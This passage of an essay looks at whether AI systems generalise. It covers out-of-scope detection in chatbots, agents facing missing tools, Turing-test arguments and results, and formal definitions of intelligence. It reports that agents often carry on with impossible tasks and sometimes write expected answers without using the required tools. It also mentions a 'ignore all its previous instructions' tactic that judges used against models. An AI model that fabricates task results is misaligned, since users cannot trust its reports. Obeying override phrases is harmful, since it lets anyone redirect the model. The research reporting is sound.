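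Qian and colleagues found that the hardest requests to reject are those close to supported topics. For example, a phone shop's chatbot can fairly easily recognise a sentence about galaxies of stars as irrelevant, but it is much harder for it to reject a question about the latest Galaxy phone when it has no intent for that question.

Their own method also measures how far a request is from the nearest training example, and reduces the classifier's confidence accordingly. If the classifier's confidence is 0.7 and the distance is 0.8, the final confidence is (1 − 0.8) × 0.7 = 0.14. This is below the platform's default threshold of 0.2, so the chatbot treats the request as out of scope. Across eight public datasets, the method detected 79 per cent of out-of-scope requests, compared with 65 per cent for a threshold alone. The two were about equally accurate on supported requests.

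### Language models on the same problem

A language model can choose an intent from a list without training on examples of those intents, but at first this did not help much with out-of-scope requests. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, found that language models struggled to detect these requests, especially as the intents became broader and more numerous. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) similarly found that models detected out-of-scope requests better when the list was shorter.

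Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, tested a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on real requests to a chatbot that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. For each request, the model either chose among the three intents that a classifier rated most probable or declared the request out of scope. It caught 40 per cent of out-of-scope requests, and 70 per cent after further training. Both before and after that training, the chatbot supported about half of the requests the model rejected.

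Their training method does not require examples of unsupported requests. They took a supported request, paired it with three intents that did not fit, and labelled it out of scope. The model could then learn to judge whether a request fits the intents it is given, instead of learning what out-of-scope requests look like.

In 2026, Rodrigues and Vas repeated the test on Larson and colleagues' dataset with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the names of the 150 intents and no examples. It caught 85.6 per cent of the out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1 per cent for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the dataset. The dataset has been public since 2019, so parts of it may have been in Claude's training data, but the gap is large.

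But Claude also raised more false alarms. Judging by the published scores, about one in six requests that it called out of scope was actually supported, compared with about one in fifty for RoBERTa. RoBERTa also assigned 96 per cent of supported requests correctly, against 89.2 per cent for Claude, and answered in 2.4 milliseconds, while Claude typically took nearly a second. A company with a stable list of intents and many examples can reasonably prefer the older method.

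Half of McCarthy's complaint about expert systems was that they were hard to extend. Language models are far easier to extend, because a developer can add an intent by adding a line to the list the model is given. When Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude the intents of each of their two apps in turn, it was right on 94.3 per cent of requests to one and 93.9 per cent of requests to the other.

Some language models can also keep to a narrow job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 20 models as single-purpose assistants, with written rules about what to answer and what to refuse. They then asked the models exam questions from unrelated subjects. On average, the models failed to refuse 12.24 per cent of these questions. In English, Llama 3.1-8B refused only a quarter. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.3 per cent and still accepted 99 per cent of the questions it was supposed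 to answer. That model was narrow but not brittle, at least on questions this far from its job.

### When a tool is missing

Developers now often connect language models to tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up or carry out an action. The resulting system, called an agent, can combine its tools in ways nobody listed, so it has no fixed list of requests. But it can still receive a request that its tools cannot satisfy and write a convincing reply anyway.

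*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated in-car assistant that has 58 tools. In 90 tasks, something the user's request depends on is missing. For example, the user asks for the fastest route to Paris, but the tool for finding routes is missing, and the assistant should admit that it can't look up routes. Each model attempted each task three times. Even the models that reason before answering got all three attempts right on only about 60 per cent of these tasks.

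Agents fail intermittently, so it is important to count only the tasks they solve on every attempt. On tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should check before acting, GPT-5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 68 per cent and in all three on 36 per cent. It could often handle the uncertainty, but not reliably, whereas a classifier with no "none of these" option misfiles every unsupported request. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute many failures to models putting the user's request ahead of the rules they have to follow.

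Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 impossible tasks from public benchmarks. They had several models solve each original task, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. They told the models being tested to judge whether a task was possible before starting. GPT-5.5, the best of nine, wrongly carried on in 23.5 per cent of cases, and the worst, a small Qwen model, did so in 73.9 per cent.

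Some of this may happen because models remember public benchmarks, more than because they fail to notice a missing tool. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a model gave the expected answer to a supposedly impossible task. In 91 of them, the model had written the answer without using any of the required tools.

Dividing the work between two models, one to plan the task by working out what it required and another to carry it out, made a large difference. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8 per cent of the impossible tasks when it worked alone. When it planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the pair carried on with 2.6 per cent. A planner that rejected every task would score even better on this measure, so a developer would also need to know how many possible tasks the pair turned down.

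Written guidance can help too. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model study successful and failed attempts at CAR-bench and write instructions for the agent, such as checking what an action requires before taking it. With these instructions, the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved in all three attempts rose from 59.9 to 94.5 per cent, but the instructions came from those same tasks. On a hidden set of tasks, their system won the benchmark's competition using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 70 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts, about 20 points more than the baseline.

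## What passing a conversation test shows

The chatbots and agents that failed did so when users typed requests their makers had not planned for. A judge in Turing's game can make such requests on purpose, since the judge may ask about anything. If a machine answers them well, its competence probably extends beyond that one conversation. Free conversation is therefore the main challenge to the first premise of the argument for unfamiliar problems.

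### Why a free conversation is a broad test

In 1637, René Descartes used a similar idea to argue that no machine could reason. He granted that a machine might utter words, but not that it could arrange them into a fitting answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test*, it seems to follow that Descartes would have accepted the imitation game as a good test of his claim.

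Turing's judge may move from a poem to a chess problem to a sum, so a machine gains little by preparing for one field at the expense of the others. Suppose a machine can handle 80 per cent of all the questions people might ask, and a judge draws ten of them at random. The machine will handle all ten only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), while a machine that can handle 99 per cent of questions will do so about 90 per cent of the time. Ten questions can therefore separate the two machines fairly well, but only if the judge draws on the whole range, because ten questions on one topic, such as the witness's weekend, test little beyond that topic.

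The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test on these grounds in his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?" *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary posted to an AI mailing list, reports his complaint that people had misunderstood and misused Turing's proposal. Dennett thought the unrestricted test was very demanding if the judge used it well. He compared it to a quick test for a great city, which checks whether a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a city that offers all of them on any given day almost certainly offers thousands of others, so the short list is a reliable sign. Dennett argued that, similarly, anything that could answer well on whatever the judge happened to pick could also do indefinitely many other intelligent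 things.

Dennett admitted that a small town whose leaders knew the list could pass the test by hiring an orchestra and renting a Rembrandt. He still thought the test was worth keeping, because this would be an absurd amount of trouble.

Critics often call the imitation game behaviourist, meaning it treats thinking as nothing more than outward behaviour. In *Turing's Brainchild*, a late introduction to Turing's paper, Dennett answers that the game is simply scientific, because thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects. He compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes clear whether the ball went in.

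### A machine with every conversation written down

The philosopher Ned Block attacks the behaviourist reading in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first removes the human judge, who may be fooled by a program as simple as ELIZA or may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. He replaces the judge's verdict with a stricter standard, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can give sensible replies to whatever anyone might type. A machine can't meet this standard by luck or because the judge asked poor questions.

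Block then describes a machine that meets the standard and has no intelligence:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a limited number of words. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
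4. When the judge replies, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine could handle "Add seven to five", which ELIZA couldn't answer, because the programmers would have stored a reply to every way of asking. But the machine only looks up stored replies. Block wrote that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He also considered the objection that it couldn't discuss current events. The programmers could model it on a castaway who has heard no news for years, since a castaway can be intelligent.

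The obvious objection to a machine that looks up stored replies is that nobody could build it. If every message from the judge had ten words, with only four possible choices for each word, there would be 4^10 different messages, or about a million. The machine needs a stored reply for every sequence of messages, so a conversation with eleven messages from the judge would require about 10^66 replies. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, and real English offers far more than four choices per word.

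Block accepted that the machine was not feasible and said that he needed only its possibility in principle. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because a single possible counterexample refutes a definition. It is a much weaker answer to Turing, who offered a criterion, or to Dennett, who thought of the test as evidence. A real machine cannot contain a table larger than the planet, so if it keeps up a sensible conversation on any subject the judge likes, it must be working out its replies by some more compact method. That method need not be general, though, since ELIZA also works out its replies, using about 200 rules.

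### The school that knew the inspector's questions

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, raised a more practical objection in 2013. It relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

Armstrong imagines an inspector who has to judge the all-round education of a group of 14-year-olds. They talk knowledgeably about the factions of the French Revolution, quickly answer questions about prime numbers and play pieces from *The Magic Flute*. The inspector is impressed, then learns that the questions hardly change from visit to visit and that the principal expected them. The pupils have studied only these three subjects for three years. They do have some ability, but the inspector can no longer infer anything about the rest of their education.

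Armstrong argued that passing the Turing test would be strong evidence of intelligence in a program that wasn't designed for it, such as one built to track rats across a city. But nearly everyone in AI has heard of the test, so he predicted that the first machines to pass would be designed entirely for that purpose. He called the extreme case "super-chatterbots", which only long and tedious questioning could expose and which would be good at nothing except talk. If someone asked one for a plan, it would adapt other people's plans into something that sounded good but failed.

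His remedy was to devise many different tests in the spirit of Turing's and keep them secret, much as researchers keep test questions out of a program's training data. One reader replied that Turing's judge can already ask anything and never has to repeat a question, whereas the school could prepare only because the inspector asked the same questions every time. The record of dedicated chatbots supports this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews a decade of Loebner Prize contests in which fairly obvious lines of questioning were enough to detect every program.

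Armstrong answered that he wanted judges to leave the agreed format. They might extend the deadline without warning, offer a bet with real money or demand a video on a set theme. He also suggested testing machines on tasks their makers had not trained them for, so that a chatbot would have to do calculus and a calculus program would have to make music.

Many people couldn't make a video or meet similar demands either, so a judge would have to try several unrelated tasks and look at the whole pattern of failures. Armstrong's reader was still right that the rules of the game allow a searching test, but judges don't necessarily conduct one. The experiments with language models show how judges use their freedom.

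### A repair that took the questions out of the judge's hands

Some researchers preferred to fix the questions in advance. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of short pronoun puzzles, which he named Winograd schemas after an example by Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People find this easy because they know how objects fit into containers. A machine can't avoid the question by changing the subject or telling a joke, as Eugene Goostman did, because the only possible answers are the trophy and the suitcase.

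In the first Winograd Schema Challenge contest, held in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent right. By 2019, programs based on language models were getting about 90 per cent. In the basic method, the program replaces the ambiguous pronoun with each possible referent and uses a language model to calculate which sentence is more probable. Researchers raised the scores further by training the models on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, later argued, with several colleagues, that the programs had beaten it without acquiring general common sense. The fixed format prevented programs from evading questions, but it also gave developers a narrow target.

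### Language models against real people

The figure of 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which was a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The person and the machine each tried to convince the judge that they were human. The machines delayed each message according to its length, so that their speed would not give them away. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 completed games, which had a median of eight messages and lasted a median of 4.2 minutes.

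Earlier experiments mostly used a simpler version, in which a judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which reviews this work, judges in one such experiment called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people only 67 per cent. Those figures are hard to interpret because they depend on how suspicious or trusting the judges are. In the two-witness version, exactly one witness is human, so a judge who can't tell them apart will choose the machine about half the time. If the machine's win rate is near 50 per cent, these judges can't distinguish it from a person in these conditions.

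The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The short set told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and added recent news and details of the game. The longer set also gave the model a persona, the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Besides GPT-4.5, Jones and Bergen tested Meta's LLaMa 3.1, the older GPT-4o and a version of ELIZA. The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

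| Machine | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't simply guessing, since they could identify the person when the machine was weak. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, they did worse than chance.

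GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met the 30 per cent standard of Turing's forecast even without the persona, though not when the students were the judges. Jones and Bergen used the stricter standard of 50 per cent.

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a real person because judges can't measure humanlikeness directly. Judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

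Another experiment used games of exactly fifteen minutes, because five minutes may be too short to expose a machine. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. In 396 games, judges chose GPT-5 over the person 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The median conversation had 22 messages, and judges in the longer conversations did no better than the others.

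The extra time may have helped a little. In the five-minute games with judges from the same website, LLaMa had won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent. But the difference for LLaMa is small enough to be due to chance, and the machines still passed. An hour of questioning, or a judge with expert knowledge, might give a different result. Jones and Bergen propose both experiments but have not run them.

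### Why the persona made so much difference

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without adding to its knowledge of mathematics, chess or geography. A test of general ability should not give such different results for a model whose general ability has not changed. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the game measures something else.

GPT-4o can write essays and programs and answer questions on nearly any school subject, but judges chose it as the human no more often than ELIZA, which can't do arithmetic. Some judges chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected of an AI. One remarked on its sarcasm, and another thought no AI would be so rude. ELIZA's ignorance helped it because by 2025 people expected machines to be polite and well informed.

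Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the result. Every program needs instructions, and a language model with none would lose at once by admitting that it was an AI. They also argue that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, since a machine has to seem more human than the person in the other window in half the games. A machine that couldn't follow the conversation probably couldn't do this with slang alone. These arguments reasonably support the claim that the models passed, but they don't show that passing requires general intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness.

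Seeming human and being intelligent may have been more closely linked in 1950 than they are now. Machines then couldn't hold a conversation about poetry or chess, so their lack of intelligence was the main obstacle to seeming human. Now a machine often has to hide what it knows to seem human. Turing foresaw part of this when he allowed his machine to pause and then give a wrong sum.

### What the judges asked

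Dennett's defence depends on a judge who uses the freedom to ask anything. Jones and Bergen classified the judges' strategies, counting a game more than once if the judge used several:

- In 61 per cent of games, the judge made small talk, asking about such things as the witness's day or job.
- In 50 per cent, the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences.
- In 19 per cent, the judge simply asked whether the witness was human.
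- In 13 per cent, the judge checked whether the witness was aware of its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game.
- In 12 per cent, the judge tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events.

Turing's sample questions about sonnets, chess and sums mostly belong to the last group. In terms of the earlier calculation, most judges drew all their questions from a small part of the range, where language models are strong. Questions about human experience were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training data contains a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

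Judges who typed nonsense, hit keys at random, or used a well-known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all its previous instructions, identified the person more often than judges who used any other strategy. These tactics may work because they take the model outside the conversations it was trained on, which would be a kind of brittleness. But few judges tried them, and those who did may have been better judges in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

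The reasons judges gave for their verdicts had little to do with intelligence. They most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who chose a witness as human because it didn't know something, which would count against the witness in a test of intelligence.

The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific participants did, and they were better judges overall. This is only weak support for Dennett, because the students did better with nearly every strategy. Jones and Bergen suspect that shared campus knowledge helped them, such as knowing the latest slang or where to get lunch. Even so, the students judged GPT-4.5 with its persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human more than two-thirds of the time.

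### How much depends on the judge

A judge may fail to identify the machine because its words are just like a person's, or because the judge overlooks the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Each of 3,824 participants read a short story involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Each participant made one decision, with some asked to pick out the person's answer and others the machine's. The researchers did not tell the models to pose as human.

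A simple statistical program that used only twelve features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, could tell which answer was which 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5. The differences were smaller in the newer model but still detectable.

People were worse at distinguishing human answers from GPT-5's than from GPT-4's. Zhao and colleagues scored judges on a scale where 0 means guessing and the best possible result in this design is about 2.6. People looking for the machine's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When they looked for the person's answer, they scored 1.10 and 0.27. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks when it judged its own answers and people's, so the answers still differed in detectable ways. Human judges still relied heavily on length, although GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, does not write longer answers than people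 do. They mostly missed GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors.

Whether a chatbot passes therefore depends partly on the judges, and one that passes now may fail if judges learn what to look for. People who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's answers. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in their games, perhaps because a live witness, unlike a written answer, can adapt to the judge.

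The medium also affects the result. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in spoken dialogue. Listeners judged real speakers to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese, but no machine reached 40 per cent in either language. Turing's test would not detect such failures of speech, because everyone in it types. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) went beyond conversation to tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours. It reported 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems and found that the gap between people and machines is narrowing.

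Better judges might rescue Turing's game as a test of ability. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, replaced the people with language models. Model B questions an unknown partner, which is either another copy of B or a different model, A, with instructions to imitate B. The two cases are equally likely. A passes if

`P(B identifies its partner correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε`

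where ε is a small allowance above pure guessing. Across nine models, scores based on these games ranked the models much as standard benchmarks do. No one had to write any questions, because the judging models made up their own.

The models also asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than human judges do. This fits Dennett's view that the test can be demanding when the judge is skilled. But the models also relied on habits of style, and a capable model can fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe a judge that asks for a password known to every copy of itself. No imitator, however intelligent, could answer without first meeting one of the copies.

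### Was the first machine to pass built only to pass?

Armstrong's forecast looked right in 2014, after Eugene Goostman's disputed victory, but it was mostly wrong if the three-party game is the standard. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 as a general-purpose language model, and its ability to pass as a person was a by-product. Jones and Bergen added only the written instructions.

These instructions, however, were fitted to the test. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study, then kept the combinations that did best. GPT-4.5 didn't pass without the instructions. UC San Diego quotes Jones as saying that it is "relatively easy" to prompt such models to be indistinguishable from people. Goodhart's law therefore applied to the character in the prompt rather than to the machine, and optimising a character takes much less work than Armstrong had imagined.

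His school analogy also needs a different curriculum to fit language models. People wrote most of the text these models train on, and the test rewards text that looks as if a person wrote it. This training is closer to the test than tracking rats would be, so a pass by GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence than a pass by the rat-tracker. But the training covers far more than three subjects. Pupils who had read most of a large library might also impress the inspector, and it would be wrong to conclude that they knew only what the inspector asked about.

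GPT-4.5 is a poor example for premise 1 because it can do many things besides chat. The premise rests on ELIZA and Goostman, which succeeded with some judges in short conversations but could do nothing else. Block's table shows only that such a machine could in principle succeed in longer, more searching conversations. No one has built a machine that can only talk but can still withstand long questioning by a determined judge.

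The conversation tests Jones and Bergen ran show little about how well GPT-4.5 solves unfamiliar problems, because most judges never gave it a problem to solve.

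## Intelligence defined as generality

Premise 2 of the argument is that general intelligence is competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations. It doesn't specify which unfamiliar problems a judge should give a machine, how to combine the results, or whether it matters what the machine knew beforehand. Four definitions of intelligence differ on these points. Three are mathematical, so anyone can apply them to simple invented systems and see where they disagree.

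### Performance in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed well-known definitions of human intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward, then acts. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a machine may not understand language, just as a dog cannot understand a goal explained in words. In their example game, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The player keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes its guess.

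An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but then gives 58. An IQ test marks 58 wrong, so its makers evidently regard a preference for simple patterns as part of intelligence.

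The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A long random string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. In the definition, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight:

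`Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)`

Here `Υ(π)` is the intelligence of agent `π`, `K(μ)` is the complexity of environment `μ`, and `V(π, μ)` is the reward `π` can expect in `μ`. The sum covers every environment whose rewards are capped and whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others gets a total of 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, slightly more than the specialist, but one that scores 0.55 gets only about 0.48. If the first two environments exchange weights, the specialist's total falls to 0.25, below both generalists.

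| Agent | Scores in the three environments | Total with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Total with weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Weaker generalist | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.481 | 0.481 |

Such an exchange is possible because the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Changing the computer alters each complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other. But even a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter accept that the ranking of agents can change. They suggest allowing only very simple reference computers, and expect the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

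The preference for simple environments is open to dispute, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Someone can accept that simple explanations are usually more likely to be right and still doubt that success in simple environments should count for more. Under the definition, competence in a hospital ward would add almost nothing to an agent's total score, because a ward is far more complex than a coin game.

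Even so, the formula ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has little weight as a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner, which records the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the most rewarding one. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it outscores Deep Blue because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter also remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to modify it.

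The basic learner is limited because it considers only the next reward. In one environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down afterward earns a much larger reward. The basic learner will stay at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while an agent that adds up the next two rewards will climb. AIXI, at the top of the scale, is a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the best expected outcome.

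No computer could calculate the scores exactly either, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check for every regularity, but people can check for many, and the definition is still useful. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't support premise 4, that researchers can measure carry-over. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest running agents in a large sample of computer-generated environments. They would replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

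### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics object that no agent can do well everywhere. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. As Chollet summarises them, any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average when all possible problems count equally.

If someone sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third, any rule they use will be right for four of the eight possible sequences. Each opening pair has two possible continuations, and any prediction matches one of them. For example, the rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "switch to the other digit" is right for the other four.

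The tie depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely. If 000 and 111 turn up more often than the rest, "repeat the last digit" wins. Legg and Hutter reply that their weights are unequal, so the theorems don't apply. They concede that a different theorem might limit the agents a computer can run, but in 2007 they knew of none. Chollet adds that the problems people meet are not a uniform sample either, since they all arise in a universe with particular physical laws. He concludes that a learner must assume something about what it is learning. In his view, the assumptions people are born with allow them to learn so quickly.

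In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. They support the theorems by arguing that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

That argument isn't decisive, because one skill, such as counting, often serves many tasks, so a system doesn't need a separate share of energy for each. Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't require success everywhere. Its weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the total, and ignoring the rest barely lowers an agent's score. That finite set may still be impractically large.

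The theorems rule out a learner that assumes nothing and outperforms other learners on average across all possible problems. They do not determine how well one system can do on problems that have some regularity, which include every problem anyone would think to give a child or a machine.

### Skill relative to practice and prior knowledge

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult's knowledge would prevent. They answer that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually may take little more than trying everything. They therefore identify intelligence with learning as fast as the problem allows. Their formula reflects this only indirectly, since a fast learner collects more reward, and it doesn't account for what an agent knew at the start.

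Chollet puts prior knowledge at the centre. His definition measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

`(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)`

and the full formula is

`I = Avg over tasks T of [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ P_C × GD / (P + E) ]`

The symbol `θ_T` is the level of skill that counts as solving task `T`, and `ω_T` is the value of solving it. The sum covers every course of practice `C` that brings the system to that level, multiplied by its probability `P_C`. A system that succeeds only after some courses of practice therefore scores lower. The remaining terms compare the lengths of shortest programs, as Kolmogorov complexity does:

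- **Priors (P)** are the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains before it practises. Knowledge with no bearing on the task adds almost nothing.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information in the practice that the system has not yet absorbed, added up step by step and divided by the length of the solution.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the system as its developers built it and the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly.

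Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. During training, the system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits these points may be "true if greater than 0", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, where the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right.

Suppose two systems reach the same score at a game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000. Let the value of that skill be 1 for both, the generalisation difficulty 0.5 and the priors 0.2. The quick learner's ten games might amount to an experience of 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow learner's experience might amount to 4.8, because it needed the same information several times to absorb it, which gives (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. The quick learner is five times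 as intelligent on this task, although it played a thousandth as many games. Chollet measures experience by useful information, not by the number of games, so thousands of games that teach a system nothing new do not count against it.

If developers had written the winning strategy into a third system, it might need no practice, but its generalisation difficulty and its score would both be close to zero.

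Some people will find this definition perverse, because a system's prior knowledge can count against it. Chollet traces the opposite view, that a machine with enough skills is intelligent however it got them, to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In 1968 Minsky defined the field as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Chollet objects that developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to win. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

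Chollet's definition is no easier to apply exactly than Legg and Hutter's, because nobody can compute the length of a shortest solution. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values, and Chollet acknowledges that this choice is subjective. He thinks researchers can currently assess systems only on tasks that matter to people, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale. He advises comparing only systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, by fixing a level of skill and seeing which system reaches it with less experience. His benchmark, ARC, is an attempt to follow this advice.

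### Breadth and level as separate quantities

A person may be good at many easy things or at a few very hard ones, and a single score for intelligence mixes the two. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure them separately. They plot the share of problems a system solves, `ψ(h)`, against their difficulty, `h`. Capability is the area under this curve:

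`Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh`

To measure generality, they first calculate the spread, which is smallest when the system's successes all lie at the easy end:

`S = √(2M − Ψ²)`, where `M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh`

Generality is then `1/S`. The table applies the formulas to three invented test-takers and problems of difficulty 0 to 10.

| Test-taker | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
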